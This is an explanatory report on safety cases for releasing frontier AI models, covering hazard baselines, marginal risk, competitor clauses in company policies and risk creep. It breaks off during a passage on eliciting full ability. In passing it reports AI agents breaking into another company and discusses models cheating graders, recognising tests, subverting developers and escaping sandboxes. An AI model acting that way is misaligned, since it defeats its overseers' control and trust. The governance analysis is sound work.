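# Safety cases for releasing frontier AI models: how the starting estimate of danger is set, and what deadlines do to it

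## What a safety case is and how AI companies use one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Nuclear operators, aircraft makers and armed forces have used safety cases for decades. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been adapting the method to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. A developer typically writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model to the public. Someone else, inside or outside the company, reviews the case before it goes to the people who make the decision.

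A safety case has three parts. The first is the developer's claim that the model, offered in a particular way, does not pose an unacceptable risk. The second is the evidence, which consists of test results, expert opinions and incident records. The third is the argument, which explains why evidence of that kind and quality is enough to make the claim believable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components because it treats scope, the conditions under which the case holds, as a separate one. Scope can also be part of the claim, since whether a model is safe enough depends on who can use it and how.

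Developers already publish plenty of evidence, so the argument is the part of a safety case most likely to be missing. Buhl and colleagues stress that neither a collection of relevant information nor a checklist of good practices is a safety case, because neither explains why the outcome is acceptable. They also treat the system as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

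An invented model, M, shows how the parts fit together. M is a chat model that its developer wants to offer to anyone with a paid account. The developer is worried about one thing in particular, M's ability to help people with little training produce a known biological agent. Everything about M, figures included, is illustrative. Its safety case has this shape:

- Top claim: M, offered through paid accounts with its safeguards switched on, does not add unacceptably to the risk of a biological attack.
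  - Sub-claim: without safeguards, M raises novices' success at the dangerous work by a known amount. Evidence: a trial in which novices attempt a harmless test task with and without M, and a log of the developer's efforts to get M to show its full ability.
  - Sub-claim: the safeguards prevent most of that extra success. Evidence: the share of dangerous requests that M's filters miss, and a report from testers whom the developer paid to get round them.
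  - Sub-claim: what remains is below a limit that the developer set beforehand, and will stay there while M is on sale. Evidence: the dated limit, the calculation, and a plan for monitoring M after release.

If all three sub-claims hold, and biological attack is the only serious danger, the top claim follows. A reviewer tests the case by looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the step from the evidence to that claim. For example, the novices in the trial may have had two weeks when a real attacker would have a year, or the paid testers may have missed a trick that some customer will find in the first month.

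### Hazard, risk and the hazard baseline

A hazard is something that could lead to harm. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives nearly the same definitions, drawing on ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety guide. M's knowledge of biology is a hazard even if nobody ever misuses it. The risk depends on how many people try to misuse it, how often they succeed and how many others would die.

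A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harm, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its answers, monitoring accounts, or restricting who can have one. Unmitigated risk is the risk before the developer accounts for these safeguards, and residual risk is what remains afterward. OpenAI called these pre-mitigation and post-mitigation risk in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

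Suppose that 100 novices attempt the test task with web search and no AI model, and 10 succeed. Another 100 attempt it with web search and M without safeguards, and 25 succeed. The difference of 15 in 100 is M's uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than without it. If the safeguards prevent 12 of the 15 extra successes, 3 in 100 remain. M passes because the developer's limit, called its acceptance criterion, is 5 in 100. These counts are a proxy for risk. Estimating the risk itself would also require estimating how many people would try and how much harm a success would do.

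The "hazard baseline" is the starting estimate that a safety case argues from. It has two parts: the chosen baseline, which is the situation the developer compares the model with, and the model's unmitigated risk measured against it. The phrase is not standard in safety engineering or AI policy. For M, the hazard baseline is 10 successes in 100 with web search alone, and 15 more with M. A different comparison, say with novices who already have a rival company's chatbot, would give a different figure. Every later step subtracts from this starting estimate, so a mistake in it carries through to the end. If M's true uplift were 30 in 100 and the safeguards still prevented four-fifths of it, an uplift of 6 in 100 would remain, and M would fail.

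### From nuclear plants to AI models

The British nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases formally, in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Buhl and colleagues write that assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had until then meant following rules about how to design a product. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could obey every rule without examining the safety of its system as a whole. Safety cases made that examination central. Defence and aerospace adopted them too, followed more recently by the makers of driverless cars. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks one main goal into smaller goals and links these to evidence.

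Safety cases have spread despite uncertainty about how well they work. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners think they are effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. Critics have long complained that a safety case can give false assurance, because a good one is hard to write and review.

Researchers began applying safety cases to frontier AI in 2024. Joshua Clymer and co-authors published a framework for AI safety cases, and Buhl and colleagues followed with a guide to using them in company decisions and regulation. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also made safety cases a research agenda. Its researchers went on to write sketches and templates for particular arguments, including the argument that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks.

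The simplest kind of argument is an argument from inability, meaning that the model could not do the harm even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a present-day model. Their objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. Experts name the abilities a model would need to cause such an event, and tests show that it lacks them. The sketch also allows for improvement after release through some further training and a year of better prompting and tools. Once progress exceeds that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

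As models improve, developers will no longer be able to argue that their models lack dangerous abilities. A developer whose model has such an ability can argue that safeguards prevent its use, which is the argument for M. It can also make an argument about the model's dispositions, that the model will not cause catastrophic harm even where it could. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to give reliable assurance for systems with much more dangerous capabilities than those of 2024.

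### What the companies do now

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for the documents it thinks developers should be required to have before continuing a frontier training run. Two months earlier, OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper has three parts: technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

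The technical safeguards OpenAI proposes include checks on training data and on the automated graders that score a model's attempts, so that training does not reward cheating, The Indian Express reported. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, attack their own sandboxes (the closed environments in which models train) to find ways out, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. The operational safeguards include written dissents before a run and approval by senior leaders. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the run should pause automatically. After an incident, the developer should look for the root cause and disclose its findings.

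The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. The Indian Express noted OpenAI's caveat that they do not cover internal or public deployment. A developer could follow all of them and still have no safety case for a release. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said rigour on the level of aviation or nuclear power would be hard to reach because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

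In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the list as far ahead of existing practice but doubted that doing everything on it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. His doubt seems right, and it applies to today's systems too. Most of the guidelines name practices that would produce good evidence but leave open how a developer should argue from that evidence that a run is safe enough.

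By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had already introduced, alongside a safety review before a model moves to its next stage. That month OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it described as a complement to its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These could serve as the sub-claims of a real claim tree, and they are much harder to establish than M's.

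OpenAI's leaders have since proposed something similar for the whole industry. The Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that they suggested companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. They left open who would enforce this.

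When a company releases a model, other documents cover part of what a safety case covers. The most familiar is the system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards that the developer publishes at launch. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two further reports that guide the company's decision. A Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report covers how the company designed its protections and checked that they work. In M's case, these two reports would contain the evidence for the first two sub-claims. The people who review both reports then judge the residual risk.

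OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to meet Californian and European law, comes closer to a full case. In it, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and to naming the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Such a record contains a claim, an argument and some of its defeaters. The company also treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may find ways to get more out of it, and it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. But OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by making what it calls a holistic judgment of all the evidence, which an outside reader can check only if the company writes out its reasoning.

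The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force since February 2026 relies on documents called Risk Reports. An earlier version came close to asking for a safety case by name. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes that version as calling for an "affirmative case" that would identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

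Who signs off at OpenAI depends on the decision. Before a release, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of safety leaders, reviews the two reports and advises OpenAI's leadership, which decides. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that the company had placed all its safety governance under this group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee such decisions. For the European Union, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the most serious risks.

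The September guidelines call for a stronger check on training runs, on paper, than the one on releases, where the safety group can only advise. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist should all review the safety case for a run, and any one of them should be able to stop it. The leaders in charge of the run should also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. But everyone with a veto is a senior manager of the company, and thezvi would add the board and some of the technical staff. The safety teams' independence also depends on whom they report to. In July 2026, OpenAI moved them under an executive responsible for both research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relayed the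 news from Wired.

The 2025 comparison describes that year's arrangements at the other two companies. Anthropic took high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so this procedure may no longer apply. At Google DeepMind, internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council reviewed and approved the response plan once a model reached an alert threshold.

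### The objection from safety engineering

Some specialists in the older discipline think AI researchers have adopted its name but not most of its methods. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York point out that the founding papers on AI safety cases justify the method by its record in nuclear power and aviation. That record supports the AI version only if the techniques behind it carry over, and in their view many have not. For example, one published template for a cyber safety case bases a claim directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

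Their main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late, mostly when the model is finished and the developer wants to release it. In established practice, a safety case begins when a system is being designed and continues until it goes out of service. Engineers identify hazards early, remove those they can, reduce the rest, and keep a running log of what they did and why. Feakins and colleagues contrast AI safety cases with those for aircraft engines. Engineers do test an engine by firing birds into it, but that is one step among many, and they trust the engine because of decisions made throughout its design. An AI developer that argues only from tests at the end is saying that its model is safe because it could not find anything wrong. Feakins and colleagues warn that such a case can become what their field calls paper safety, a document whose only function is to approve a decision already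 made.

Defenders can point out that Buhl and colleagues had already noted that in some industries a case begins before development and continues to be revised, and that they used deployment only as their main example. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but find the treatment too brief. A more substantial reply is that AI models differ from engines because their abilities come from training rather than part-by-part design, and developers learn what those abilities are by testing. For an argument from inability, tests on the finished model are the most direct evidence possible. The critics concede part of this, accepting that developers cannot wholly remove dangerous knowledge from training data and that mathematical methods of proving software correct will be difficult to apply to large neural networks. And since there is so little evidence that traditional safety cases reduce accidents,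 a departure from tradition does not in itself prove that a case is weaker.

These replies are strongest for inability arguments, which matter less as models improve. They are much weaker for a claim such as Apollo's first, that training gave a model no incentive to subvert its developers. To support that claim, a developer needs records of how it trained the model, which it cannot go back and create at launch. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address the criticism by calling for safety documents before a training run continues. But separating the safety case for reinforcement learning from the one for release is the sort of division the York researchers object to, because choices made at one stage of a model's life affect the risk at all the others.

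The late start also affects the hazard baseline. If M's developer begins its safety case after training, it may already have early results and a launch date when it chooses the comparison, the test task and the limit of 5 in 100. If it began before training, it would have to choose all three without knowing which choices would let M pass.

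## Choosing what the model's danger is compared with

A developer can describe a model's danger as absolute risk, the total risk in a world that has the model in it, or as marginal risk, the difference that the model makes. Marginal risk is a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk at the baseline

Suppose the chance of a serious biological attack in a given year would be 1.0% without model M and 1.3% with it. The absolute risk is then 1.3%, and M's marginal risk is 0.3 percentage points. Neither figure can replace the other, because a model might add almost nothing to a risk that is already far too high.

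Developers mostly work with the marginal figure, partly because it is easier to estimate. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, points out that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence from which to calculate their total probability. A comparison needs less evidence. M's developer could measure uplift in its first trial without estimating how many people would attempt an attack. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for AI systems that take over an existing process. The true outcomes needed to judge either system may arrive late, cost too much to collect or stay unknowable, so comparing the two systems is more practical.

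Marginal risk also fits the decision a company has to make. If M's developer keeps M off the market, the 1.0% remains.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than for dangers that AI creates, such as a model escaping human control. Without AI, the risk of an escape is zero, so its marginal and absolute risks are the same. The paper also recommends stating the increase in absolute numbers, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. For the same reason, "M quadruples success" is a poor summary of a trial, since it could describe a rise from 5% to 20% or from 0.1% to 0.4%.

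### Four baselines for one model

M's developer then runs a second trial with a harder task, which is also harmless but more closely resembles the dangerous work. Fewer people complete it. The success rate is 5% for people with web search and no AI model, 12% for people who also have the developer's previous model, 18% for those with a competitor's model, and 20% for those with M. For simplicity, these figures are exact, though real trials give ranges. The developer's policy sets a capability threshold at 10 percentage points of uplift.

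| Baseline | Success at the baseline | M's uplift | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, no AI model | 5% | 15 points | Yes |
| The developer's last model | 12% | 8 points | No |
| A competitor's model | 18% | 2 points | No |

M is equally capable in all three rows. The choice of row also affects whether M meets the developer's other limit, which allows 5 points of uplift once safeguards are working. M's uplift over the competitor's model is 2 points even without safeguards, so the developer could switch them all off and M would still pass.

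The comparison with people who have no AI model measures all of M's help. It is easy to explain, and it doesn't change when another company releases a dangerous model. But it also counts help that people could already get elsewhere. If a would-be attacker already has a chatbot that takes him to 18%, keeping M from him makes a difference of much less than 15 points. The comparison is also getting harder to set up, because search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, and a control group that reads them is using AI.

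Williams and colleagues list a slightly different "human" baseline, in which testers compare the model's own score on a task with people's scores. This can show that the model matches an expert, but not how much a novice gains from using it.

A developer can also fix the baseline at a past date. Anthropic does so for its capability threshold for models that could stand in for the few world-leading specialists able to develop new chemical or biological weapons. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong, said in a June 2025 report on thresholds that fixed dates offer consistency and clear benchmarks. It also warned that they could put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals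 take fewer precautions, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If a laboratory publishes an easier way to make M's biological agent, people with only web search will do better than they did in 2023, and a developer using the 2023 baseline would wrongly attribute that improvement to M.

Comparing a model with the technology of a fixed date is also hard in practice. Companies withdraw old models, so a developer may have to compare its new results with old ones from a different task. The date can also be ambiguous, since "2023-level technology" could include or exclude that year's chatbots.

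The developer's previous model is the most convenient baseline because the developer has full access to both models, can test them in the same way, and learns what the new release would change. The UK's AI Security Institute made this comparison in 2024, when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. But the result depends on how much the model changes between releases, and any mistake about the old model carries over to the new one. M's predecessor was 7 points above web search. Comparing M with its predecessor gives nobody a reason to examine those 7 points, even if nobody examined them closely at the time.

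A competitor's model seems the most realistic baseline, since it reflects what an attacker could use if M didn't exist. But the figure is hard to interpret unless the developer specifies whether the competitor's safeguards were on. Suppose the 18% comes from people who used the competitor's model with its safeguards removed, while ordinary customers, who face its filters, reach only 7%. An attacker who moves from the filtered model to an unfiltered M gains 13 points rather than 2. The competitor could also fix or withdraw its model a month after M's launch. M would then still be on sale, but the justification for releasing it would no longer hold.

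### How small increases add up

A baseline that moves with each release can hide a large rise. Suppose that success with web search is 5% and that a developer releases five models, each compared only with the one before. Each adds 4 points. Success goes to 9%, 13%, 17%, 21% and finally 25%, and no release comes near the 10-point threshold. The intermediate figures cancel, so the total depends only on the two ends:

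(9 − 5) + (13 − 9) + (17 − 13) + (21 − 17) + (25 − 21) = 25 − 5 = 20 points

Had the developer kept web search as its baseline, the third release would have crossed the threshold, with an uplift of 12 points.

The total is the same if the five models come from five companies, each comparing its model with the best one already on sale. Each company can then truthfully report that it added only 4 points. A lower threshold would help less than one might expect, because a developer that foresees a 12-point jump can split it into three releases of 4 points or six of 2. Limiting the total requires either capping the number of releases as well as the danger each one adds, or measuring every model against the same fixed baseline.

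*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, is mainly about this worry. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes whichever available models already do most to enable harm. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they mean. It warns that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make every model look safe when judged only by the risk it adds, while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, made up of the companies whose policies would produce this process, calls it "risk creep".

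The sum does cancel, but how much that matters depends on what else has changed. If companies that sell synthetic DNA have become better at screening orders, a success rate of 25% on a test task may mean less danger than it once did. A developer can allow for this without counting other companies' models. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, took roughly this approach. It let the company relax its safeguards if society's defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available, but not if the information had spread through other companies' language models. On that view, a catastrophic risk from another company's model did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's model to pose the same risk.

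The workshop paper recommends that developers state which kind of baseline they are using, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. It does not ask them to give up post-AI baselines. Preparing to reduce the combined risk is the hardest recommendation to carry out, because no single developer controls the total, and a developer that reports only the risk its own models add may not notice when the total has become too high.

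### Competitors' models in company policies

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety policies for frontier models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these policies refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table paraphrases the wording they reviewed.

| Company and version | How other companies' models count |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures |
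| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may adjust security levels if public models with weaker security have much the same capabilities |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
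| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers uplift over existing tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It looks for material uplift over public research or existing tools, such as internet search |

The count of six includes some inference, because the passages that the GovAI researchers quote from Amazon never mention competitors. The researchers say only that Amazon's "existing tools" might include other models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described when competitors' models might lead them to relax protections that a model would otherwise need, while Meta and Microsoft use the comparison with competitors to help decide whether a model counts as dangerous in the first place. Meta's definition has the most far-reaching consequence. Read literally, it means that once one company has released a model that makes a catastrophe possible, an equally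 capable Meta model could never reach the critical threshold. The GovAI researchers note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained their reasoning. Anthropic reasoned that if another company had already released an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection, relaxing its own protection would add little risk. OpenAI wrote that such a release could raise the baseline risk of severe harm and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce that risk. The argument has some force. If an attacker can get the same help from another chatbot, M's filters won't stop him, but they will still inconvenience biology students and cost the developer money. Williams and colleagues accept that the reasoning is intuitive. They add a motive that none of the companies put in its policy, that stricter safeguards can slow a company down and lose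 it customers.

### Why the comparison is hard to make

To justify relaxing its safeguards, a company would have to show that a competitor's model is as dangerous as it thinks, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would leave the total risk roughly unchanged. Williams and colleagues treat these as three successive steps and find serious difficulties with each. The policies they reviewed do not explain how companies would carry them out.

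Companies already struggle to measure their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. A company may have only published results for a competitor's model, and these can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. If it overestimates the danger of the competitor's model, its own model looks safer. For example, if people with the competitor's model actually succeed 9% of the time rather than 18%, M's uplift over it is 11 points and M crosses the threshold. Joint testing would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic ran evaluations together in 2025.

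Judging a competitor's safeguards is harder still. Companies keep some protections confidential, and an outsider who tries out a model may not discover all of them. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods, such as filtering answers or training the model to refuse. Since companies appear to lack rigorous ways of judging their own safeguards, the GovAI researchers doubt that they could judge anyone else's. A company that misjudges a competitor's safeguards is likely to miss protections that exist, which again makes relaxing its own look harmless.

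Even with perfect information about the competitor, the effect on total risk depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues name three conditions: attackers must know that the competitor's model would help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. An attacker may use the best-known chatbot, so removing its filters helps him even though a more dangerous model exists elsewhere. Or he may split the work between two models.

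For accidents, such as bad medical advice or encouragement of a suicidal user, the number of people exposed matters most, and every company that lowers its protections exposes its own customers. The argument is weakest for loss of control. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping control, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%. Shared flaws could lower that figure, but two escaped models that exploited each other's abilities could make the outcome worse.

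The argument is most convincing for models that anyone can download. A company can test such a model directly instead of relying on its maker's account, users can often strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to allow a company to use open models as a comparison when it decides how well to protect its own model from theft. That makes sense, because guarding a model closely achieves little if an equally capable one is free to download. It is less clear whether companies may compare themselves with competitors when they set safeguards against misuse. The availability of an open model doesn't by itself justify weaker safeguards there, because running one takes equipment and skill that a novice may not have.

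Even if every company judges its competitors correctly, the one with the weakest safeguards effectively sets the baseline for the others, and a single release can give several companies a reason to relax their safeguards at once. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if companies also count the models they expect from competitors, each can behave recklessly partly because it predicts that the others will. Williams and colleagues compare the companies' reasoning to a defence that asbestos mines might offer. A miner works at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause his cancer. Each mine could argue that he would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

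Other industries do compare new systems with existing ones. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Under GAMAB, the standard for the next train rises as trains get safer, whereas the competitor clauses let a company lower its protections when someone else's are poor. The GovAI researchers find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. A passenger on the new train is also not on the old one, so equal safety per journey keeps the total danger from rising much, but an attacker can use both M and the competitor's model.

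They do find a closer precedent in research on dangerous viruses. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk from one more fairly low. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, while frontier AI developers mostly are not.

### The wording since Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's 2025 clause is no longer in force. The company rewrote its policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has no provision for lowering required safeguards when a competitor's are weaker. Anthropic has less need of such a provision because it now separates its own plans, which don't depend on what others do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful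 ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

The rewrite gave competitors' behaviour a larger place in Anthropic's policy, but the old policy already took it into account, as the clause in the table shows. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change from inside Anthropic, earlier versions had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The company is therefore too generous to the old policy when it describes its earlier promise to reduce its models' absolute risk as having applied regardless of what other developers did.

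In return, Anthropic agrees to explain itself more. Its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must assess the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution is small compared with that of other companies' models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that publishing both assessments lets the company signal concern about risk across the industry. Absolute claims don't require a precise probability. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

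If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by its small share of that risk, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits come from continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a "major role" in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

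These requirements improve on the 2025 clause, but they leave the important judgments to the company. Anthropic doesn't define a "high" industry-wide risk or a "major role". It defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. Much of the dispute is about whether those risks are unavoidable. A company that thinks nothing can stop its competitors from being reckless will reach a different answer from one that thinks regulation or an agreement could restrain them.

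For models capable of automating AI research, Anthropic also makes commitments that use competitors to raise its own standard. If it has a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again delaying if necessary. This second promise is very limited, because it no longer applies if even one of those competitors can't make the argument. The company says it would still strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

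OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, has stricter conditions than Anthropic's old one had. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own safeguards only if it judges that doing so will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the change, keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim. This prevents a company from copying the weakest developer, but safeguards could still decline gradually if a competitor with a similar clause weakened its own in response. OpenAI has said it is rewriting its framework, so the clause may change.

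Google DeepMind narrowed its wording before the GovAI review. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the policy's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but kept the provision on security levels and the argument that some protections achieve little unless the whole field applies them.

### How to state a baseline

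*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* concludes that developers must define the baseline clearly, because it is often uncertain whether it includes current AI systems and, if so, whose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows international standards in placing the choice of criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage, before anyone identifies or analyses particular risks. The choice of baseline belongs in that stage too, because a limit of 5 points can't be interpreted until the developer has said what the points are measured from.

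A usable statement for M would contain four entries:

- Date: 1 March 2026, before the developer has any results from M.
- Tools: web search with AI-written answers switched off, and no AI model.
- Users: adults with no laboratory training, who have two weeks to complete the task.
- Changes: none so far. For any later change, the developer will record the date, the reason, and M's uplift under both the old baseline and the new one.

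The date lets a reviewer work out which models and published methods people could have used. The list of tools shows whether "without AI" includes a search engine's summaries. If the developer adds a competitor's model, the entry should give its version and whether its safeguards were on. The users matter because different people succeed at different rates with the same tools. A trained biologist might succeed 40% of the time with web search alone, and a reviewer could learn little about how much M helps her from the uplift for novices.

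The developer can report several comparisons. M's safety case could give the 15 points over web search as the figure that counts towards the threshold, and the 8 and 2 points as further information for the people deciding on release. It should also give the 20% itself, because accumulation is easy to miss in a list of differences.

A developer can have good reasons to change a baseline. Suppose a model as capable as M becomes free to download in May. The developer might then record: "15 May 2026: added the downloadable model, because novices can now use it at no cost. Uplift is 15 points over web search and 1 point over the downloadable model." A reviewer could accept or reject that reason, and would want to know how close M was to launch when the developer thought of it.

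## Estimating the danger before safeguards

Once the developer has set a baseline, it can estimate how much danger M would add without safeguards. It describes how M could lead to harm, chooses tests that stand in for parts of that path, and tries to bring out M's full ability in those tests. It then compares the results with the baseline and uses the comparison to estimate the probability of harm or to make a decision about a capability threshold. Tests can provide only some of the numbers needed, so experts have to supply the rest.

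### Describing a path from model to harm

A risk model describes how a hazard could lead to harm and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building, which sets out the chain of events, and risk estimation, which puts numbers or ratings on it. In one possible scenario for M, a man with no laboratory training decides to attempt an attack, asks M for help, completes the technical work and carries out the attack, and people are hurt. Writing down the chain shows the developer which steps M could affect. M might make the technical work easier, and it might also lead more people to think an attack is worth attempting.

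Engineers have standard ways of drawing such chains. An event tree starts from one event and branches according to whether each later event happens. A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. If a fault tree for M shows that an attacker needs both technical advice and a particular piece of equipment, blocking either one blocks that path.

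Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates of AI risk mostly stop at measuring what a model can do. A high score on a biology test describes the hazard, so it is an input to a risk model, but it doesn't show how many people would try to misuse the AI model or how many others would be hurt. They also argue that a safety case can't replace a risk model, because the writers of a safety case look for enough evidence to support a claim, while risk modellers try to find every serious path to harm. If M's developer thinks only about novices, it could write a convincing case without ever considering a trained biologist who needs help with one difficult step. A good risk model can be part of the evidence in a safety case, for instance to show that the developer has found the main hazards.

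Nobody can list every path to harm for a general-purpose model, as Touzet and colleagues acknowledge. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) therefore sort scenarios by attacker, target and method of attack, then model a representative selection. The two papers share most of their authors, who work at the research group SaferAI, so they are not independent support for the approach.

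### Choosing tests and bringing out full ability

M's developer can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so it can't directly test the claim that M gives novices little help with that work. Instead, it has to test the claim that M gives them little help with a harmless task that needs similar skills. Touzet and colleagues point out that this kind of substitution is common in safety cases and always introduces some error. A reviewer should ask how closely the harmless task resembles the dangerous one, because good results on a poor substitute are very weak evidence about the dangerous task.

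Written questions are the cheapest tests, but they are becoming less useful. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the company's models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. Passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either, because a model can know a lot of biology without being much help to a beginner in a laboratory. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". To resolve it, a developer needs tests that are closer to real laboratory work, which are usually slower and more expensive.

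Whatever the test, the result depends on how hard the developer tries to get M to do well. This work is called elicitation. M's developer would switch off the filters, use a version of M without its training to refuse, give it the tools that an attacker might have, and ask specialists to write the prompts. It would also let M try more than once. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts with a probability of

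1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

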